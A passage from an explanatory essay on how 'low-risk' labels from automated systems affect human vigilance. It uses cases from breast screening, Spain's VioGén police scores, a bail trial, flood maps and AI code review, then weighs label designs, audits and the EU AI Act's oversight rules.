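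Vara compares the arrangement to an autopilot that alerts the pilots when they need to take back control. As long as ATMON raises no alarm, it is in effect labeling the whole site low-risk, and the people responsible for the site could become complacent.

This has mostly not happened yet. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, programmes can use the new version only where national guidelines allow it, and Vara does not expect them to adopt it straight away. Vara says more than 60% of Germany's screening programme already runs on its software, but Constantin found that the company's market-share figures differ between three documents.

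## Low-risk labels in policing, courts, flood zones and software review

Hospitals can eventually find out which "normal" tags were wrong. Labels on people are harder to check, because the authorities' response can change the outcome. Police protection may keep a woman with a high score safe, while a woman with a low score may come to harm because she didn't receive it.

### Spain's scores for partner violence

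Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks the woman a series of questions and enters her answers, and the software calculates her risk. In the version used until 2024, the risk levels ran from negligible to extreme. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe that version as a conventional statistical tool with a fixed list of risk factors, so it was not AI.

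The risk level helps determine how much protection a woman gets. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that an officer was supposed to contact Lina again within 30 days because she was rated medium risk, but she died before then. A high score would have brought an earlier follow-up. Judges can also consider the scores when deciding on restraining orders.

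A low score therefore reduces care by rule, much as a low score in the Swedish screening trial meant one reader instead of two. Officers would be complacent if they stopped looking for signs of danger that the score missed, but not simply because they followed the schedule.

The evidence for this is mostly a single figure, the rate at which police accept VioGén's risk score. Officials told The New York Times that the rate is about 95%, although police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence points the other way (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) gives the same figure from an audit by the consultancy Eticas, which had only limited data. Critics quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* say that some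 officers rely on the software blindly.

But 95% acceptance could also come from officers who think carefully and usually agree. They enter the answers themselves, so the score already reflects some of what they noticed. Martinez and colleagues also report that officers could raise a level but not lower it, so anyone who thought a level was too high had to accept it.

### Counting deaths after a low score

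By the time of the New York Times investigation, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women who had been assessed with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 such killings, 55 of the women (56%) had scored as negligible or low risk.

Whether this figure shows that the assessments failed depends on what share of all the assessed women had those scores. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the 98 cases are typical.

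| Share of all assessed women who scored negligible or low | Their rate of being killed, compared with women who scored higher |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.9 times as high |
| 56% | The same |
| 80% | 0.3 times as high |

The 55 deaths are the same in both cases, but the scores would be worse than useless for predicting killings in the first and fairly informative in the last.

Killings are also very rare among these cases. AlgorithmWatch reports that 600,000 cases had gone through the system by January 2020, so the 247 known deaths amount to fewer than one in 2,400 cases. VioGén's main score estimates the chance of any new violence, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders, and the factors that predict repeated threats may differ from those that predict a killing. VioGén had no separate scale for very serious or lethal violence until 2019.

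Figures for repeated abuse are more useful because they have a denominator. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. These are false omission rates, and they are hundreds of times higher than the rate of known cancers among the German scans tagged "normal". Some women's organisations say a low score makes no sense, because reporting a violent man to the police is dangerous in itself. But whether 14% should count as "low" is a question about the designers' threshold, and the figure doesn't show how carefully officers worked.

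To find out whether the scores reduce care, researchers would need to know what officers would have done for the same women without the scores. Officers might have given every woman the same limited protection, or followed hunches that were worse than the software. AlgorithmWatch found hardly anyone who thought women would be better off without VioGén, but those are opinions. The published research is fairly positive, according to The Markup, but critics object that the evaluators work on the tool with the government. Gemma Galdon, the head of Eticas, argues that without outside audits the ministry can't tell whether a death after a low score is an isolated case or a sign of a fault.

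The government responded to the criticism mainly by changing the system. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025. A new version, VioGén 2, had been running since October 2024, and the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) gives 1 July 2025 as the start date for the accompanying police protocol. The trade union CCOO says the new protocol drops the lowest risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Ministry of the Interior's official site for the system, *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, shows VioGén 2 still in use in 2026 and mentions a board that reviews fatal cases.

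Dropping the most reassuring label may make officers more careful with the women who would have received it. It will also make the "low" label look more accurate. If the new version otherwise sorted women as before, those women, whose rate of further harm was 8%, would join the "low" group, whose rate was 14%. The rate among "low" cases would then fall to between 8% and 14%, even if nobody was any safer.

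### A randomised trial of bail recommendations

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared bail decisions made with and without risk scores, a comparison that VioGén lacks. Soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula based on age and criminal history, scores the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioner the scores and recommendation in only half of the hearings, chosen at random.

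In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The counts below come from the paper's 2024 version, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the commissioner didn't see it | Cash bail when the commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
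| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

A low-risk label reduced the use of cash bail by 3.4 percentage points (first row), which could be due to chance. Recommendations to require cash had a larger effect, 8.3 points.

Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where they saw it and 69.9% of cases where they did not. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway, and the 75.5% figure alone doesn't show how often commissioners deferred to the formula. The 95% figure for VioGén has no such comparison, so that system's effect on decisions could be large or almost zero.

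Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined whether the recommendations reduced two kinds of mistakes: releasing someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because the person did not get the simple release. But random selection makes the two halves alike, so on average they contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble after a simple release. Suppose that share is 70%. If 55% of all the people in one half get a simple release and stay out of trouble, the remaining 15% of the 70% had to post cash needlessly. If the figure in the second half is 57%, only 13% did. The difference would be 2 points whatever the true share was.

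Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake. They also estimated that following the formula every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner's decisions did.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports modest changes in decisions but no significant change in outcomes. People committed new crimes in 28% of the cases with the scores and 27% of those without. Griffin and colleagues suggest this was because the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well and bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

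So the trial is good evidence that the recommendations did not cause serious harm, but it could not have detected a small amount of harm. In the interim data, the low-risk recommendation led to about 21 extra releases without cash bail. If a quarter of those people committed new crimes, as in the whole sample, and bail would have stopped all of them, the recommendation would have led to about five extra people committing crimes. If bail deters only 5% of people, it would have led to about one.

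The trial also measured only decisions, so it would have missed a commissioner who skimmed the files of people with low scores but still decided the same way. Commissioners who saw the scores in half of their cases may also have learned roughly how the formula worked and applied it to the rest, which would make the measured effect too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests partly to reduce this spillover.

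### Flood maps and levees

American flood maps mark land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Engineers make the maps with flood models, not AI, but being outside the marked area works much like a low-risk label.

The flood-zone boundary puts houses with nearly the same risk into different categories. A house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. A house with a 0.9% yearly chance can fall outside the boundary, and it has a 24% chance over the same period. If owners just outside the boundary buy far less insurance than owners just inside, the difference in risk can't explain it.

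But the rules also change at the flood zone's boundary. Inside the zone, owners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance, and new houses generally have to stand above the expected flood level. A drop in insurance at the boundary might therefore show only that people obey the law. Owners without a mortgage would be a better test of the label, because the insurance rule does not apply to them on either side. Even for them, though, the price of federal insurance depended on the zone until a reform that began in 2021.

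A levee, an embankment that holds back a river, reduces flooding and can also change the risk label of the land behind it by taking that land out of the high-risk zone on the map. Geographers call the building that follows the "levee effect". Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 0.5%, and a flood would destroy $100 million of buildings. The expected loss falls from $2 million a year to $500,000. If people then build another $100 million of houses there, the expected loss rises to $1 million, which offsets a third of the levee's benefit. If the value behind the levee grows to four times the original, the expected loss returns to $2 million and the offset is 100%. Floods are then rarer, but each one destroys four times as much.

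Building behind a levee may still be sensible if the land is worth more than the added risk, and the new houses might otherwise have been built somewhere just as likely to flood. Comparisons of land with and without levees can't separate the effect of the low-risk label from the effect of the levee itself, and planners tend to build levees where towns are already growing. At most, such comparisons can show that people respond to official protection, but they can't measure how much less care people take because of an AI label.

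### Code that an automated reviewer has checked

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. Automated tools now comment on many of these requests first. If the tool flags nothing in a piece of code, a person may take that as a low-risk label. One respondent to a survey in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume the tool had already reported any problem.

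*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports the closest experiment. It analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers of small programs in which the researchers had planted faults. The developers did a third of the reviews alone, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a sham AI review that listed every planted fault.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as those working alone. ChatGPT's reviews had identified 42% on average, so the developers added very little. If they kept everything ChatGPT had found, they caught only about 14% of the faults it had missed (8 of every 58), far below the 50% of all faults that unaided developers found. This comparison is rough because the 14% mixes a median with an average, and the faults ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find.

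They do not seem to have made less effort overall. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that the AI reviews saved no time. Developers with ChatGPT's reviews mostly stayed on the lines it had commented on. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, while those working alone commented on 484. ChatGPT's comments may have drawn their attention away from other code without making them think that code was safe.

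*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an explicit label. Its 34 participants each reviewed nine real code changes, along with an AI verdict to accept or reject each one and varying amounts of explanation. In the version with the most agreement, they followed the verdict 89% of the time. But every participant saw a verdict for every change, so the experiment, like the VioGén figure, can't show how often people would have made the same decision alone.

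None of this research measures whether people read the same code less closely when an automated reviewer has passed it. Records from real projects show more about how reviewing has changed, but they don't show why.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of changes that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

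The average change probably received less care, but the number of changes had roughly tripled, so the number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers may have trusted the bots or had no time to do more. Late in the period the company also began to let some changes through on automated approval, so its policy caused part of the fall in human review.

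The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but faults can stay hidden for years, and some never lead anyone to undo a change.

In open-source projects, by contrast, review activity rose after maintainers adopted an AI reviewer. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 project maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more changes, and there were about 14% more review comments per change. This makes a simple collapse in effort seem unlikely. However, some of the extra comments may be the tool's own or replies to it, and more comments do not necessarily mean closer reading.

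People may also change what they look for. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent. Leaving small errors to the tool is sensible if it catches them reliably. Developers in the survey also worried about relying on AI too much, and those who used it for reviewing did not find keeping up any easier.

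The best evidence that reviewers relax with experience comes from reviews of code that AI had written, rather than code that AI had checked. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes submitted by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

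Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected them just as closely. That is doubtful, because a sensible reviewer who expects fewer faults will also inspect less closely, and code with fewer faults gives reviewers less to comment on. The same reviewers did not become more lenient towards code written by people, and their approval rate for it fell over the period. Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, so they could not tell how much of the drop in scrutiny was a mistake.

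## Which label designs and work rules keep people careful

Employers can try to keep people careful with low-risk cases by changing what the label shows, when it appears, how people train, which part of the job they keep, or which cases they see. Researchers have tested versions of most of these remedies, but few tests counted how many hazards people caught in cases the system had wrongly labeled low-risk. Some remedies raised accuracy because people overruled the system less, not because they checked more.

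### A yes or no instead of a score

Most AI systems calculate a precise score, and designers must decide how much of it to show. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) compared several options with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience. Each specialist approved or denied 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. In four of the conditions, they also saw some output from an AI system that estimated the applicant's chance of repaying on time. The output "yes, above the threshold" meant that this chance exceeded a set level, so it was in effect a low-risk label.

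| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The full score, from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Specialists did better with the yes-or-no signal at 50 than with the full score or no AI, and they decided about 3 seconds faster than with the full score. Hiding information can help because people give their own opinion too much weight. A specialist who dislikes an application may reject it despite a score of 60. If the screen shows only "above 50", the specialist can't tell a 60 from a 95, so the signal is more persuasive. The other two thresholds were in the wrong place, and specialists did no better with them than with no AI.

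The advantage over the full score shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.9 when Dreyfuss and Hoong adjust for which applications people happened to get. It also came from specialists deferring to the AI, which alone would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so whenever they overruled it they were more likely to be wrong than right. A more persuasive signal helps in that situation. But a more persuasive "normal" label could do harm when a radiologist can see tumours that the software misses, because the radiologist needs to be able to resist the label.

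The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of 50 suits tasks where both kinds are equally bad. If missing a hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless check, a case is worth checking whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1%. Users may not choose good thresholds themselves, since many of the loan specialists preferred one above 50.

### Showing, hiding or rounding the AI's opinion

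*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a larger experiment on fact-checking that measured effort as well as accuracy. Paid American participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and saw the AI model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

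This drop in effort did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's rating made people's own evidence less reliable mainly for statements the AI rated as probably false. For those, the chance that their own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points over all statements. A bigger problem was that people relied on the AI too little. When it was fairly confident, they would have done better to copy its answer, but they didn't, mainly because they overrated their own judgement.

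In the second stage, about 2,000 people worked under five designs. In two of them, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people saw only the rest. The accuracy figures and average times cover all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Design | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's rating | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
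| People decide everything and see a rating rounded to three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people see its rating on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people get no rating on the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Rounding the rating to three levels made no clear difference. Agarwal and colleagues call this design "Stoplight", but participants saw the numbers 24%, 57% or 81%, not colours or words. The result suggests that people lose little when a score is rounded, but the study didn't test whether a green light is more reassuring than the number it represents. The coarse signal may have helped the loan specialists more than the fact-checkers because the specialists had nothing to add to the AI's score, while the fact-checkers could look things up.

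Hiding the AI's rating on the uncertain statements also did almost no harm, because a rating near 50% gives people very little information. When a rating is that uncertain, a designer can leave people to judge on their own.

Other changes to a label have weaker support, such as the boxes around suspicious areas and the deleted results in the chest X-ray experiment.

### Judging first, seeing the label second

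Some workplaces ask people to reach their own view before they see the system's label, so that the label can't cut their search short. This gives up most of the time a low-risk label is supposed to save. If the "normal" tag in German breast screening really cut the median reading time from 30 seconds to 16, making radiologists read first would add about 39 hours of reading per 10,000 tagged scans.

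A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's label may still notice a faint shadow and then dismiss it when the word "normal" appears. Showing the AI's result after the first reading makes more sense for alerts, such as the German one that appears only after a radiologist has judged a scan unsuspicious, because a late alert can only prompt a second look. But people who expect an alert to catch their mistakes might read less carefully the first time.

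To test whether order matters, the loan experiment showed specialists the AI's output before the application in a random 10% of cases. In most cases, specialists also had to state their own estimate before seeing the second piece of information. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that neither the order nor the required estimate systematically changed people's decisions. But specialists saw the AI first in only about 600 decisions, too few to rule out a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points, about the size of the experiment's main effect. Loan specialists also read a short list of figures, while a radiologist has to search an image, so an early label could matter more in radiology.

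### Practice with failures

People who have seen a system fail may check it more than people who have only heard that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants who saw it make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice than the others did, but still not all of it. Because the sample was so small, the experiment is better evidence about checking than about how many wrong recommendations people catch.

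That result fits the alarm experiments, in which students who had seen the alarm miss dozens of failures rarely trusted its silence. It also fits the finding that instructions alone do little. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study missed most of the unflagged dangerous prescriptions even after being told to double-check everything.

Airports extend this kind of practice into daily work. Software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught them. These planted threats give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. They also give screeners good reason to keep looking, because even someone who will never see a real bomb on the job can expect a planted image soon.

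A hospital could do the same with tagged scans. At the German rate of 1.3 known cancers per 10,000 tagged scans, a radiologist who reads 5,000 tagged scans a year will see one of these cancers about every 18 months. Planting one old cancer case among every 200 tagged scans would add 25 a year. The extra reading would take only minutes, but the hospital would need a reliable way to withdraw each planted case before anybody contacted a patient.

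The larger drawback of planted cases is probably false alarms. People who expect more hazards report more of them, as the Swedish radiologists did when they read a test set in which half of the women had cancer. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of, and readers may learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at finding anything else.

### Keeping part of the job

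Drivers with partial automation may stay more involved if the car lets them share the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems keep helping when a driver moves the car to one side of the lane, while Tesla's and General Motors' systems stop steering.

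The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. When the car overtook a pickup and trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line, owners of shared-steering systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the pickup was weaving, they were 48% less likely to say so. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands, but owners of shared-steering systems were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane. They therefore seemed more willing to steer in general, but their answers about their hands differed from the other group's only when there was a possible hazard.

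Most owners believed their system kept working when they steered, whether or not it did, so the difference is probably due more to habit than to knowledge. Alexandra Mueller, who led the research, suggests that drivers become reluctant to step in if they have to switch the system back on every time.

The survey can't establish this because it recorded what people said they would do, not how they drove. Each group contained owners of only two makes, and people who buy Fords may differ from people who buy Teslas. IIHS included one hands-free system in each group, so hands-free capability is unlikely to explain the gap.

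Monitoring the driver is a stronger remedy, but people adapt to what the monitor measures, as the Tesla drivers did when they learned the timing of the reminders. Eye-tracking cameras are harder to get around, but they can only check that a driver is facing the road, not that the driver has noticed anything. Most drivers in the Munich simulator still reacted late when the car failed to respond to a speed sign.

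### Warnings about the system's mistakes

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check a chatbot's answers for problems such as invented facts or overconfidence. If the second model finds a problem, a yellow or red marker appears under the answer. Otherwise, a green marker appears with the words "No issues detected", which is a low-risk label.

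Forty-five frequent chatbot users ran the extension for two weeks. In the first week, it checked their conversations without showing the results, and in the second it showed the markers. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that the extension had made them more aware of potential harms.

Their behaviour changed much less. Users questioned, fact-checked or asked for sources after 8.7% of flagged answers in the first week, when they couldn't see the flags, and 10.8% in the second, when they could. The increase was not statistically significant when Elangovan and colleagues compared each user across the two weeks. In the survey, users also reported doing less of all five checking habits while the markers were visible, but only the fall in looking for alternative viewpoints was statistically clear.

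Some users seem to rely on the extension for part of the checking. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and another said that without it "I sometimes don't think to check". This trust may be misplaced, because in a test on 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, the checking model's verdict on whether there was any problem matched theirs 75% of the time. If its mistakes were split about evenly between missed problems and false alarms, roughly a quarter of the conversations it marked as problem-free did have a problem. However, what counts as a problem is partly a matter of opinion, since an independent person agreed with the researchers only 71% of the time.

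The warnings might still teach people to verify answers. Two to three weeks after the trial, 26 users said that when they chatted without the extension, they now verified answers more than they had before the trial. But they were judging their own habits from memory, there was no comparison group without the extension, and they had earned up to $40 for rating the warnings, which gave them an unusual reason to read them carefully.

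### Removing the human check from the safest cases

If people add little to the cases that a system clears, an organisation can stop asking them to look. The fact-checking experiment is good evidence for this. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than when people saw its rating and decided every statement, and human time fell by more than half. People did worse on those statements because they sometimes overruled a correct answer. Full automation was less accurate than dividing the work this way, at 73.3%, because people were better than the AI on the statements it was unsure about.

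The benefit of keeping people involved shrinks as systems improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results of pairing people with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using its ratings and what they had learned about how people respond to ratings. With web access, the model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. They predicted 83.0% accuracy if people saw its ratings and decided every statement, and 86.7% if people decided only the 14% of statements where they were expected to beat the model. The last two figures are forecasts because no participants worked with this model. The figures may understate the model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that Agarwal and colleagues examined came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

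A human check that has become a formality can also do harm by making other people feel safe. A hospital manager who knows that a radiologist reads every tagged scan may see no need to audit the software, even if the radiologist only glances at each one. The need for an audit would be obvious if nobody read the scans.

The first argument against removing the human check is that some mistakes are much worse than others. In the fact-checking experiment, calling a false statement true was exactly as bad as calling a true one false, so it made sense to let the AI decide when it was only about 70% sure. No hospital would accept a "normal" tag that was wrong 30% of the time. For rare and serious hazards, removing the check makes sense only if the system is far more reliable than that and people are poor at catching what it misses even when no label has made them less careful.

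The labels also have to stay reliable. Agarwal and colleagues could measure how reliable GPT-4o's ratings were because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers. Few workplaces have comparable data. Even where error rates have been measured, a new scanner, a new type of fraud or a software update can make them wrong. People who read the cleared cases might notice such a change, but if they stop reading them, someone has to check for it deliberately.

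A reasonable compromise is to drop the routine check only where even people who don't see the label catch very few of the problems the system misses, and to use some of the saved time for random audits. At 30 seconds per scan, reading 10,000 cleared scans takes about 83 hours, while auditing a random 5% of them takes a little over four.

### How to test a label before using it

Testing the software alone can't predict how carefully people will work with it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and about a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patients. They worked without AI, with its predicted chance of an emergency, with its notes highlighting important data, or with both.

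Compared with their performance without AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that they no longer told the two apart, and a larger fall means that they were more concerned about non-emergencies than emergencies. Adding the notes to the predictions, another attempted remedy, didn't significantly change the results.

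The researchers recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, badly and in between, and reporting these results separately. They developed and promote the testing method they used, but their advice seems right regardless, because an average can hide rare failures. The follow-up analyses in AI Frontiers also suggest that participants failed to recognise when a prediction was wrong, rather than being lazy, so a test that measured only their effort would have missed the problem.

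The most important measure for a low-risk label is how often people using the system catch the cases it wrongly labeled low-risk, compared with similar people who see the same cases without a label. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in this catch rate from 80% to 60%, researchers need about 80 readings of wrongly labeled cases in each group, for example 10 readers with 8 cases each. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 readings per group. The true numbers are somewhat higher because one person's readings tend to resemble each other.

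Cases that the system wrongly cleared have to come mostly from archives, where later events have revealed the errors. At a false omission rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting 80 of them from new work would take about 80,000 cleared cases. Researchers should mix them with many correctly cleared cases so that readers don't become unusually alert. They should also record reading times and the results on uncleared cases, to tell whether people used the time they saved to find hazards elsewhere.

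An organisation needs to know how often the label is wrong, and it can estimate this by auditing a random sample of cleared cases. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cleared cases is actually hazardous (the false omission rate) and auditors check 3,000 of them. They will find an average of 3 hazards if they miss nothing, or 2.4 if they catch 80%. At 30 seconds a case, the audit takes 25 hours.

Three hazards give only a rough estimate of the rate. An audit that finds exactly 3 is consistent with any rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000, so it could easily miss a doubling of the rate. An audit expected to find 3 hazards will find none about 5% of the time, even if the auditors miss nothing. To estimate the rate to within about 50% either way, they would need to find around 16 hazards, which means checking 16,000 cases. If the true rate is as low as the 1.3 per 10,000 known from German screening, they would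 have to check about 23,000 cases to find even 3.

Auditors should not know which cases the system has cleared, since the label could mislead them as well. The easiest way to do this is to remove the labels and mix the cleared cases with others. Some hazards will be invisible to any auditor, so the organisation also has to track later outcomes.

The comparison with unlabelled cases needs repeating after several months because people's habits can change, as some drivers' did within weeks in the Volvo trial. The repeat test should use new cases and include a group that doesn't see the label, since everyone may have become faster, more skilled or more tired. An organisation can also hide the label on a small random share of its daily cases, much as commuters in the Utah trial drove without automation one day a week. Reading times and referral rates would then show whether people were treating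 labelled cases differently, long before there were enough missed hazards to compare.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much or without thinking. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps the people who oversee them stay aware that they may have this tendency. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the risk, and the provider can build them into the system or identify them for the organisation that uses it.

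These duties don't apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, Article 14 will apply to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. It will apply to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A hospital could therefore keep using older software for years without these rules applying, unless the software is intended for public authorities.

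Article 14 does not generally require a person to check every case, so a system could handle the safest cases alone as long as people can oversee it effectively. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for the police and border control.

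The article also sets no minimum catch rate and does not require a comparison between people with and without the label. A provider might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning in the manual or a short course. Nearly all users of the browser extension said they had become more aware of AI's mistakes, but their checking barely changed.
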